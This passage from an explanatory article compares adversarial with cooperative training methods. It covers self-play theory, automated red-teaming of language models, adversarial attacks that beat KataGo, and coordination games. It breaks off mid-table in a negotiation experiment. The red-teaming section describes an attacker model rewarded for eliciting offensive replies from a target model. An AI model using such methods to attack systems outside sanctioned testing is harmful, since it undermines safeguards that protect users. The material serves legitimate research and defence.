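# When Adversarial Training and Red-Teaming Outperform Cooperative Methods

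## What makes a set-up adversarial, and what is it compared with?

Adversarial methods in machine learning train or test a system against an opponent, which may be a rival player, an attacker, a critic, or a setter of problems that the system cannot yet solve. Cooperative methods reward every part of the system for the same outcome. Ordinary training has no second party, only data and a measure of error. Some of the field's best-known results came from adversarial methods, including the programs that surpassed human experts at Go, chess and poker. It is less clear how much the opposition itself contributed, because adding an opponent usually also adds new data, extra computation and a harder task, and any of these might explain the results on its own.

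In this comparison, a set-up counts as adversarial if one party earns reward from another party's failure. The definition depends only on incentives, not on how the parties talk to each other. For example, two language models that argue are not adversaries if both earn the same reward for a correct joint answer.

Reinforcement learning is a kind of training in which a model acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a cycle. At each step the model, called the agent, receives an observation and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. Training changes the agent's policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each action, to maximise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards usually counting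 for less. When several agents act in one environment, each can have its own reward function. If they all share one, the setting is fully cooperative.

Self-play is training in which an agent plays with or against copies or past versions of itself, so that the other players improve as the agent does. It can be cooperative or competitive. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes it as playing "against or together with" a copy, which covers a team of clones with a common reward as well as two clones playing chess. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of tree-search methods applied outside games, found that the term's meaning varies from author to author, and that many authors claim to use self-play without any obvious form of it.

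Most of these schemes also need a verifier, which is the program, rule or trained model that decides whether an answer is correct or who has won. The rules of chess do this exactly, but legal arguments have no such rulebook, and the verifier is often another model whose mistakes training can exploit.

### The incentive as a single number

Let X be player 1's own score in some game and Y player 2's. Player 1 receives

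R₁ = X + λY

and player 2 receives R₂ = Y + λX, where λ is a number between −1 and 1. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, use this formula in a negotiation game between language models. At λ = 1 the players are fully cooperative, at λ = 0 each looks after its own score, and at λ = −1 they are in strict competition.

If X = 6 and Y = 3, then with λ = 1 both players receive 9. This is a common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same reward. With λ = 0 they receive 6 and 3. With λ = −1 player 1 receives 6 − 3 = 3 and player 2 receives 3 − 6 = −3. These rewards sum to zero, as they do for any scores when λ = −1, because R₁ + R₂ = (1 + λ)(X + Y). This is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. When rewards do not cancel in this way, the game is non-zero-sum, and both players can gain or both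 can lose.

The value of λ affects whether player 1 has a reason to sabotage player 2. Suppose player 1 can give up one of its own points to destroy two of player 2's, changing the scores from 6 and 3 to 5 and 1. Player 1's reward would fall from 9 to 6 under full cooperation and from 6 to 5 under self-interest, but it would rise from 3 to 4 under strict competition. Sabotage raises player 1's reward only when λ is below −½. Self-interested players may still clash, since a hat that one negotiator takes is unavailable to the other, and Liao and colleagues accordingly call their λ = 0 game "semi-competitive". But neither player's reward rises merely because the other's score falls.

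An older paper, *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2015), varied incentives in a similar way in the video game Pong. It fixed the penalty for missing the ball at −1 and varied the reward for getting it past the other player from +1 down to −1. At +1 the game is ordinary zero-sum Pong, and at −1 both players lose a point whenever the ball goes out, whoever missed it. (The sign runs the opposite way from λ.) The screen, the paddles and the learning algorithm stayed the same, so only the incentives changed, which few tasks outside games allow.

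### Five uses of the word

"Adversarial" covers at least five arrangements, and evidence about one of them does not transfer to the others without further argument.

The most familiar adversarial set-up is a game between rivals, where each player earns reward by defeating the other. Debate before a judge has the same structure, since the advocate whose case the judge prefers wins and the other loses.

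Another kind of opponent judges generated samples. In *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), a generator produces samples and a discriminator estimates whether each one is real. The generator is rewarded for fooling the discriminator, which is rewarded for classifying samples correctly. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that the pair can also be seen as cooperative, because the discriminator gives the generator information about how to improve. This seems right as an account of the information that passes between the networks, but their rewards remain opposed, so the set-up is still adversarial if the term is defined by rewards.

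A recurring worry about this kind of training is mode collapse, in which a model's output narrows to a few patterns that earn reward. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of a generator that maps too many different inputs to the same sample. Outside image generation, the same problem can affect an automated attacker. Once it finds a successful phrase, it can keep earning reward by repeating that phrase with small variations, which reveals very little about the target's other weaknesses.

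Training on worst-case inputs doesn't require a second learner. The adversary is a search procedure that takes an ordinary input, such as a photograph, and looks for the small change that most increases the model's error, so it succeeds when the model fails. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "adversarial example" for a modified test input that makes a model misclassify or misbehave. Much of the technical literature uses "adversarial training" only for training on inputs of this kind. "Worst-case input training" is a clearer name for this narrow practice.

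Red-teaming is the deliberate search, by people or models, for inputs or situations that make a system fail. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), one language model writes test questions, the target model answers them, and a trained classifier, acting as verifier, flags offensive replies. When the question-writer is trained with reinforcement learning, it is rewarded for drawing out such replies. Human red teams have more mixed incentives. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red-teaming should aim to improve the product rather than to find clever ways to break it, and so should examine the surrounding organisation as well as the model. In the formula, one might say that λ is negative within a single test, where the tester scores if the system fails, and positive over the whole project, where tester and developer both want the system to work.

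The last type of adversary is a setter of hard tasks. *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025) pairs a student, which earns reward for solving tasks, with a teacher that receives the negative of the student's reward. A setter rewarded this way can do well by setting tasks that nobody can solve. To prevent this, *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) adds a second solver and rewards the setter by how much that solver outperforms the one being trained. If a maze has no exit, both solvers score nothing and so does the setter.

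### Testing and training

Adversarial testing finds failures and leaves the model as it was. Adversarial training finds failures and then updates the model on them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give a formula that contains both. Ordinary training chooses the model's parameters θ to minimise the average loss L(θ, x, y), a measure of error on inputs x with correct labels y. Mądry and colleagues replace this with

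min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where δ is an alteration to the input and S is the set of alterations that the attacker may make, for instance changes of at most a certain size to each pixel. The inner step, the maximum, is an attack on a given model. The outer step, the minimum, trains the model against that attack. This is a minimax objective, one that selects the option whose worst case is best. Someone who carries out the inner step and stops there has tested the model; someone who alternates between the two has trained it.

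Red-teaming often stops at the attack, but it can also include efforts to fix what the attack finds. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes an effort to discover, measure, and try to reduce harmful outputs. These separate aims need separate evidence. An adversary is the better tester if it finds more failures, or more serious ones, for the same effort. It is the better trainer if the resulting model fails less often afterwards, including against attacks that weren't used in training. An attacker could easily be good for testing and useless for training, for example if each repair fixed a single phrase.

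If a red team finds forty harmful replies, we know that at least forty exist, but not how often an ordinary user would meet one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites Anthropic's description of red-teaming as a qualitative approach that can precede quantitative evaluation, and notes that automated methods have blurred the line between red-teaming and safety benchmarking. This matters for any claim that one method "finds more", because two teams may have counted different things.

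### What the adversary has to beat

"Adversarial training works better" is an incomplete sentence until someone supplies the alternative. There are four common ones.

Ordinary training uses a fixed loss on fixed data, so the measure of error and the examples stay the same from start to finish. This is the natural baseline for an engineer deciding whether an adversary is worth the trouble. However, the comparison makes it hard to tell why an adversary helps, because the adversarial model has usually trained on more examples, including different and harder ones.

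A frozen opponent, one that receives no updates during training, is a closer comparison. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) trains agents for the card game Big 2 against their current selves, saved earlier versions of themselves, or a fixed scripted player. *MARSHAL* (2025), which trains a language model on strategic games, also compares self-play with a fixed-opponent variant. Self-play and fixed-opponent training both involve an opponent, so if self-play wins, the likely reason is that its opponent changes and improves. The result doesn't show whether hostility contributed.

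One can vary the hostility by replacing the rival with a partner who shares the reward, which moves λ from −1 to 1, but this changes the task as well as the incentive. A Pong player that keeps the ball in play for a very long time does very well under a shared penalty, but this doesn't show that it can win a point. Training scores can't be used for the comparison either, because the average reward in zero-sum self-play is always zero, however well or badly both copies play, as Liao and colleagues observe. Comparing rivals with partners requires a separate measure on which both kinds of training can succeed or fail, such as play against an outside opponent.

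The remaining comparison is with equally hard data produced without an opponent. If an adversary's problems defeat the learner 40 per cent of the time, the control uses problems from another source that also defeat it 40 per cent of the time, with the same scoring, but nobody is rewarded for the failures. This is the strictest comparison because it tests the most plausible rival explanation for the adversary's advantage, which is that its problems are simply harder. Hard examples teach more than easy ones on many tasks, and a good textbook can supply them. Difficulty alone cannot explain an advantage that survives this control. If the advantage vanishes, the adversary was a convenient source of hard problems, which may still be a good reason to use one.

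The match is hard to achieve. Randomly generated tasks involve no opponent, but they may also be too easy. Dennis and colleagues note that randomly placed obstacles will seldom form anything like a maze. Attacks recorded against one learner and replayed to another may be less difficult for the second, because they were aimed at weak points it may not share. Difficulty has to be checked for the learner that trains on the data, and rechecked as it improves.

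A fair comparison also gives both methods the same total compute. Suppose a search for worst-case inputs takes ten gradient steps for every update of the model. The adversarial run then does roughly eleven times the gradient work of an ordinary run with the same number of updates, so matching the runs by updates favors the adversarial method. A live opponent may need training as well, which adds to the difference. With the same compute, the ordinary method could train for longer or use a larger model.

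The test should also be independent of both training runs. A model trained against a particular attacker has an advantage on that attacker's attacks, just as a model trained on fixed data has an advantage on similar data. Held-out problems, unfamiliar opponents and new attacks reduce this advantage. Using a verifier that had no part in the training also helps, since one model may otherwise do better only because it has learnt more about the verifier's errors.

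*Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (2026) is an example of such a design. One run has a live adversary and a reward for surviving its attacks. The control is otherwise identical, with a checkable reward, comparable compute and no competition. The study compares the two runs on a held-out reasoning measure and on how much of its score each model keeps under attack, case by case. It also repeats the comparison with different random seeds and has a judge model assess both models' arguments in random order and without labels. The remaining weakness of this kind of design is that a weak adversary would make competition look useless even if a strong one helped. The study therefore adds a pilot with a stronger opponent, which the researchers updated to the student's latest version in every round.

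## Why does self-play work so well in two-player zero-sum games?

The theoretical case for training against an opponent is strongest in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The minimax theorem shows that these games have an optimal strategy, which self-play can aim for. A program that plays this strategy is guaranteed a minimum average score against any opponent, including those it never faced in training. The argument fails if the game has more than two players or isn't zero-sum.

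### What the minimax theorem guarantees

Suppose player 1 uses strategy x and player 2 uses strategy y. A strategy may be mixed, which means that it assigns probabilities to moves, such as rock half the time and paper the other half. Write u(x, y) for player 1's expected score, so that player 2's is −u(x, y). John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that, if each player has finitely many options,

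max over x of [ min over y of u(x, y) ] = min over y of [ max over x of u(x, y) ] = v

On the left side, player 1 commits to a strategy and player 2, knowing it, chooses the reply that hurts player 1 most. On the right side, player 2 commits first and player 1 replies. Replying is never worse than committing, so the left side cannot exceed the right. By the theorem, the two sides are equal, and v, the number they both equal, is the value of the game.

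In a Nash equilibrium (x*, y*), neither player gains by deviating alone. Because y* is the best reply to x*, player 1 gets at least u(x*, y*) by playing x*, whatever the opponent does. Because x* is the best reply to y*, player 1 can't get more than u(x*, y*) against y*. So player 1 can guarantee this score and player 2 can prevent anything higher, which makes it the value v. Every equilibrium therefore has the same value.

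Equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable. If (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria, then x guarantees player 1 at least v, the value of the game, and y′ allows at most v, so (x, y′) is an equilibrium too. Two programs could therefore train separately, arrive at different equilibria, and still each get their equilibrium payoff when they played each other. This isn't guaranteed in cooperative games. Everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both equilibria, but a driver who keeps left may collide with an oncoming driver who keeps right.

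An equilibrium strategy guarantees only v, which in a symmetric game is an even result. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, playing each move a third of the time breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, although paper would win every round.

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of the guarantee:

exploitability of x = v − min over y of u(x, y)

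Always playing rock has exploitability 1, because an opponent who plays paper wins every time. If a player instead chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, paper is still the best reply. It wins against rock (½), loses to scissors (¼) and ties with paper, for an average gain of ¼, so the exploitability is ¼. Playing each move a third of the time has exploitability zero.

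### Replying to the latest opponent and to all past ones

The obvious way to train is to find a strategy that beats the current one, adopt it, and repeat. In rock-paper-scissors, this cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Exploitability stays at 1 at every step, even though the training record looks like steady progress because each version beats its predecessor in every game.

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, replies instead to the average of everything played so far. Start with rock. The best reply is paper, and it is still paper when the record holds one rock and one paper. With one rock and two papers, paper and scissors do equally well. If the learner switches moves whenever there is a tie, it goes on to play three rounds of scissors, three of rock, three of paper and so on, and the record develops like this:

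| Rounds so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.11 |
| 99 | 34 | 32 | 33 | 0.01 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the learner's average play approaches one third for each move, but an opponent who predicts its move in any given round can still beat it. Because only the average is safe, a program that keeps only its newest version may still be exploitable.

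In poker, some cards are hidden and a player has to bluff at the right frequency. Counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, handles this by tracking regret, the amount by which another action would have done better than the one taken. If a player in rock-paper-scissors chooses rock against paper, they score −1. Paper would have scored 0, a regret of 1, and scissors would have scored 1, a regret of 2. Next time the player chooses paper with probability ⅓ and scissors with probability ⅔, in proportion to the regrets. The poker version keeps a running total of regrets for every situation a player can distinguish from their own cards and the bets so far, and weights each regret by the probability that chance and the opponent's play lead to that situation.

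Low regret gives low exploitability because the scores cancel. Let A be player 1's average score over many rounds, and let x̄ and ȳ be the two players' average strategies. If each player's average regret is at most ε, then

max over x of u(x, ȳ) − A ≤ ε  and  A − min over y of u(x̄, y) ≤ ε

Adding the two inequalities cancels A and shows that the most player 1 can win against ȳ is at most 2ε more than the least x̄ can win against any opponent. Since v lies between these two numbers, each average strategy has an exploitability of at most 2ε. The cancellation requires player 2's score to be exactly −A, so it fails in a game that isn't zero-sum.

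Population methods apply the same idea to neural networks, whose strategies are hard to average directly. Policy-space response oracles, a method Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps a collection of past strategies and plays them all against each other. It then finds an equilibrium mixture of these strategies, trains a new strategy to beat that mixture, and adds it to the collection. In rock-paper-scissors, a collection that starts with rock first gains paper, which beats rock. The equilibrium between those two is to always play paper, so the method adds scissors next. With all three in the collection, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time, and the process stops because no strategy can beat that mixture on average.

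The league that trained AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, was a larger version of this. Its main agents played against current and past members of the league, and more often against those that beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, were trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole, so they didn't need to play well in general.

Researchers are still studying how to choose the past opponents. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) trained two sides in alternation, each against a fixed set of opponents from the previous generation, on Pong, a cat-and-mouse game, and a game of pursuers and evaders. Choosing opponents by tournament results produced stronger and more varied strategies than choosing them by how differently they behaved.

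### What self-play achieved

AlphaGo, also from DeepMind, learned first from records of human games and then improved by playing itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from the rules alone. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. That network predicted them better than the self-play network did but played worse Go. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, then the leading conventional engine, it won 155 games and lost six.

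KataGo, a free Go program by David Wu, builds on AlphaZero, as Wu explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Its neural network takes a board position and gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A tree search explores likely continuations and picks a better move than the network alone would. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choice and the winner of the finished game. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that training KataGo's strongest network at that time took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single V100 graphics processor. Even without search, that network could compete with top professionals.

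Poker shows the link between theory and results most clearly. In 2015 researchers at the University of Alberta used a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation to solve two-player limit hold'em almost exactly. They calculated that their program, Cepheus, had an exploitability of about a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. No-limit poker, where players may bet any amount, is too large to solve this way. Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, solved a simplified version of the game in advance and refined its strategy during play. It beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands in 2017.

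AlphaStar reached StarCraft's Grandmaster rank in 2019, placing it above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. Unlike AlphaZero, it began by imitating human games, because an untrained player acting at random in StarCraft almost never finds a sensible strategy.

Self-play gave these programs several advantages over learning from human games. The supply of human games is limited, while a program can keep playing itself as long as it has computing power. The rules decide each game exactly, so the verifier has no errors for training to exploit. The difficulty also rises with the learner's skill. At any level, a program playing its own copy wins about half the time, so games stay close and each result carries information. Imitation has no such mechanism, so even a perfect imitator of human experts would play only as well as they do.

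These results strongly support self-play over imitation. They are weaker evidence that the adversarial setup itself helps, because none of them comes from a matched comparison with a friendly partner or with equally hard positions from another source. How much of the skill carries over to other tasks, such as mathematics, is a separate question.

### Superhuman programs that lose to weak ones

Wang and colleagues tested whether KataGo, a program trained entirely by self-play, had easily exploited weaknesses. They trained an attacker in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, updating the attacker only on its own moves so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than copy it. The attacker's tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker could query the network on any position but couldn't see its weights. It played early, weak versions of KataGo first and moved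 on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass when the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go, which a sceptic could call a technicality. After the team added a hand-written rule against premature passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

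A second attacker, trained against the repaired program, exploits a more serious weakness. It induces KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures all of it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Go players measure a program's search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines per move. At 4,096 visits, a level the team judged much stronger than any human, KataGo lost 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. The attacker loses to human amateurs, and its training used about 14 per cent as much compute as KataGo's.

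If each player takes each colour equally often, the value of Go is a win rate of one half. A player that loses 97 per cent of its games to an attacker therefore has an exploitability of at least 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5. The true figure could be higher, because a better attacker might exist.

People can carry out the attack too. A Go expert on the team learned it by studying the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90 per cent of the time. He won even after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Finbarr Timbers and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues describe, also trained a similar attacker against a replica of AlphaZero, and it won 65 per cent of games when the replica searched 800 visits per move. Measurements like these take a lot of compute. *Robust Agents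 in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) proposes a way to search for situations in which an agent fails that uses less compute and doesn't require training an attacker.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new network, and the attacker won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

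Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried harder to find a lasting defence. They tested KataGo's later networks, which had seen more than twice as much training on ring positions. They also ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve, with 18 per cent of the defender's games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Finally, they replaced the type of network. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small patches, which might explain why it misjudges a large ring, so they trained a Go program on a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of the board more directly. New attackers beat all three:

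| Defending program | Attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, no ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring attacker | 512 | 81% |
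| After nine rounds of attack and defence | The same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack leads KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating the board prevents it from recapturing. Starting the search from an attacker that had not yet learned to build rings revealed this new kind of weakness.

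The defences had some effect. The separately trained attacker almost stopped winning once the defender searched 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, an account by FAR.AI, the research institute behind the work, reports that the ring attack's success rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65 to 27 per cent when the search rose to 65,536 visits. But the defender learned to counter each attack separately, whereas a human who has understood one ring can handle the next, because the differences between them hardly matter. Tseng and colleagues found that repairing a known attack takes much less compute than finding a new one. In their nine rounds, the attacking side used 18 times as much compute as the defending side, which limited how many attacks the defender could train on.

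*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, presented in 2025, combines the two kinds of network. The combined network handles ring-shaped patterns better and wins 60.9 per cent of full-board Go games against a set of KataGo models, up from 53.6 per cent. Better handling of known patterns is encouraging, but KataGo's own retraining had also achieved this before new attackers beat it. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, training on blind spots was still under way through 2025.

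In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, with a head start of two stones. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he had studied the program for months and won the deciding game by solid territorial play. The match is poor evidence of exploitability, because even a perfect player might lose after giving an opponent two stones. Shin also said that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. Self-play would plausibly produce this habit, since a trap works only against an opponent who falls for it, and a copy of the program usually doesn't.

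### Why strength against copies is not low exploitability

Playing strength is an average over the opponents a program meets, while exploitability depends only on the one that does best against it. Suppose one opponent in a million uses the ring attack and always wins. Learning to stop it would raise the program's average win rate by one in a million, which is far too little to noticeably affect ordinary training.

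Self-play makes such opponents even rarer. The program plays a copy with the same strength and the same way of evaluating the board, which gives it little reason to explore. When both copies misjudge rings, neither tries to attack one, so neither loses games by building one, and the error persists. Tseng and colleagues consider this a likely cause of the weakness, having ruled out the convolutional network.

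Wang and colleagues also found the rock-paper-scissors pattern at a superhuman level. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. This is a serious counterexample to the 2020 argument by Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues that such cycles fade as players of real games improve. If the cycles did fade, the latest version of a strong program would be a reasonable stand-in for the best.

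All of this is consistent with the minimax theorem. The proofs for fictitious play and regret minimisation assume that each reply, or each regret, covers every situation in the game. Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, so a neural network trains on a tiny fraction of them and has to generalise to the rest. The proofs also apply to the average of all past strategies, while KataGo's users download a single network. Because neither player in Go has hidden information, some strategy without randomness is optimal. A single network could therefore be impossible to exploit in principle, but self-play training doesn't check whether the current one is.

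Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both suggest two possible remedies, population methods and steering training towards an equilibrium, as DeepMind did for the board game Stratego. A league with dedicated exploiters seems more promising, since an exploiter is rewarded for the kind of narrow, otherwise weak play that beat KataGo. It would also take a lot of compute, and it would help only if the exploiters found many different kinds of attack. Anne and colleagues note that self-play searches for the most robust strategy rather than for all the ways to beat a given opponent.

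### More than two players

With three players, the zero-sum condition places no real limit on the game. Any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who makes no decisions and receives minus the sum of the other two scores. The original two players still face the same choices, and any conflicting equilibria remain.

In one three-player game, each player chooses heads or tails. If all three match, nobody scores. Otherwise, the odd one out loses 2 points and the others gain 1 each, so the scores always sum to zero. Everyone choosing heads is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone loses 2 points, and so is everyone choosing tails. But a player who learned to choose heads by training with other heads-players loses 2 points every round against two tails-players. Unlike in two-player zero-sum games, equilibrium strategies here aren't interchangeable and don't guarantee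 a result against unfamiliar opponents. Tossing a fair coin does better, but still loses 1 point on average against two opponents who always match each other, even though everyone scores 0 in both equilibria.

Regret minimisation loses its guarantee with three or more players for the same reason. Each player can still drive its own regret towards zero, but the players' average strategies need not form a Nash equilibrium, and even if they did, the equilibrium would not protect a player from the others' combined choices. Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus nevertheless beat professionals at six-player no-limit poker in 2019, with a strategy it developed largely through self-play. Poker players seldom gain by helping one another, and the rules forbid collusion, which may be why self-play worked there without a theoretical guarantee.

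## What happens when the players have to cooperate?

In a common-payoff game, where players share the same reward, neither player gains by hiding anything from the other, and self-play usually finds two strategies that work very well together. But this training only tests how well those two strategies work with each other. A strategy that is perfect with one partner can score nothing with another, whereas an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees a minimum expected payoff against any opponent.

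Self-play searches for the pair of strategies (π₁, π₂) with the highest expected shared reward J(π₁, π₂). In many games, several pairs achieve this maximum, and which one a training run finds depends on chance factors such as the random starting weights. The agents therefore learn a convention, a way of acting that works because the partner expects it. Cross-play measures how much an agent's score depends on such conventions by pairing agents from separate training runs.

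### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to a game with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without talking. If they pull the same one, both receive its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9.

Self-play settles on one of the nine levers that score 1, because the odd lever scores only 0.9. A second training run also settles on one of the nine, but probably a different one. If each run is equally likely to end on any of them, the two agents match with probability 1/9 and average about 0.11 in cross-play. They would have scored 0.9 if both had chosen the odd lever. More training or a better learning algorithm wouldn't help, because an agent that scores 1 with its own copy already has the highest possible score.

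The remedy that Hu and colleagues propose, other-play, changes the objective. It uses the game's symmetries, which are relabellings φ that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping two levers that both pay 1. The agent then maximises

the average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

which is its expected reward with a partner whose strategy has been randomly relabelled. If the agent always pulls lever 3, the relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so the average is 0.11. No relabelling can move the 0.9 lever, since no other lever has its payoff, so pulling it yields 0.9 every time. Over 30 training runs, other-play agents all chose this lever and coordinated with one another, while self-play agents scored 1 in training and failed with agents from other runs.

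Other-play needs a list of the symmetries in advance. The proof that it is the best method assumes that the partner's designer also uses it. People may coordinate in other ways, for example by pulling the leftmost lever.

### Hanabi and Overcooked

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They try to build five stacks, one for each colour, in order from one to five, for a maximum of 25 points. Players have a limited number of hints, each of which points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one number, so good players give hints extra meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a team in which the hint "blue" means that the partner should play the first card from the left. The convention fails if the partner thinks the hint is only about blue cards.

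Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random seed. Two of the methods also trained agents to predict whether each of their own cards was playable.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
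| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Scores with the training partner are almost identical, so they cannot be used to infer the differences in cross-play. In one pair of self-play agents, the first hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but the second took it to mean "play your second card". The prediction task alone helped slightly more than other-play alone. Hu and colleagues attribute this to agents relying more on the literal information a hint gives about the cards.

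Agents trained with other-play can still develop secret codes. Other-play shuffles the colours so that no single colour can acquire a special meaning, but one agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), agents trained this way tend to hint a card's number when they want the partner to play it. A partner who expects colour hints would have to learn this convention.

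The researchers then asked 20 members of a board-game club to play one game with each of two bots. With the other-play bot, people averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games. With a leading self-play bot, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85 per cent. The test was small, and the two bots came from different training set-ups, so other-play may not account for the whole gap. The result also shows a limit of cross-play as a measure, because the self-play bot had averaged 20.99 with bots that differed from it only in their random seed, yet did badly with people.

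Another remedy is to train with many partners. Hu and colleagues trained a population of agents together, but it didn't produce high cross-play scores in Hanabi. The reason may be the same as in the lever game, where everyone in one population can settle on lever 3 while everyone in another settles on lever 7. A population should help more if its members hold different conventions, because the learner then has to adapt to whoever it meets.

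Much of the work on varied partners and on human data uses Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen, fill a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it. Micah Carroll and colleagues showed in 2019 that agents trained with a model of human play, built from recorded games, did better with people than agents trained by self-play. In 2021 DJ Strouse and colleagues got good results with human partners without such recordings. They trained one agent with a range of separately trained partners, including early versions of those partners that still played badly.

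How well self-play agents from separate training runs work together depends on the kitchen layout. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) paired such agents in several layouts in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. In the simplest, a single cramped room, the agents often converged on the same routine and worked together well. In layouts with more than one workable route, they scored very poorly together. In a kitchen where one cook has to pass onions to the other, two groups of self-play agents were completely incompatible, although they differed only in how strongly training had encouraged random actions.

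Language models might do better, since they learn many human conventions from text, but the evidence is still thin. In *MARSHAL*, a small language model trained by self-play on noughts and crosses scored 50.5 on a reduced form of Hanabi, against 55.6 for one trained on that game itself. This is a striking result for a model that had only practised against a rival, but each model played Hanabi with its own copy, so the scores don't show how well it would play with a stranger. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) pairs different language models at Hanabi, but only in one arrangement, which adds increasing numbers of copies of a stronger model to a team with one weaker player. Its researchers call for a more systematic study.

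### One negotiation game, three incentives

The experiment by Liao, Tomlin and Klein comes closest to isolating the effect of the incentive. Two language models divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each knows only its own value for each item, and neither can score more than 10. They exchange messages, then each privately submits a list of the items it claims. If the two lists add up exactly to the available items, each player scores the value of its items. Otherwise, both get zero. Liao and colleagues ran this game with the three values of λ introduced earlier: 1 for full cooperation, 0 for self-interest and −1 for strict competition.

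The model was GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022. In each round, two copies played 500 games, and the researchers recorded every game from both players' points of view. They kept the records with above-average reward, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. They also paid people on a crowdsourcing site to play with the models under the first two incentives, and collected 1,175 games.

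| Incentive | Partner | Score before training | Score after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | Own copy | 0.7 | 12.1 |
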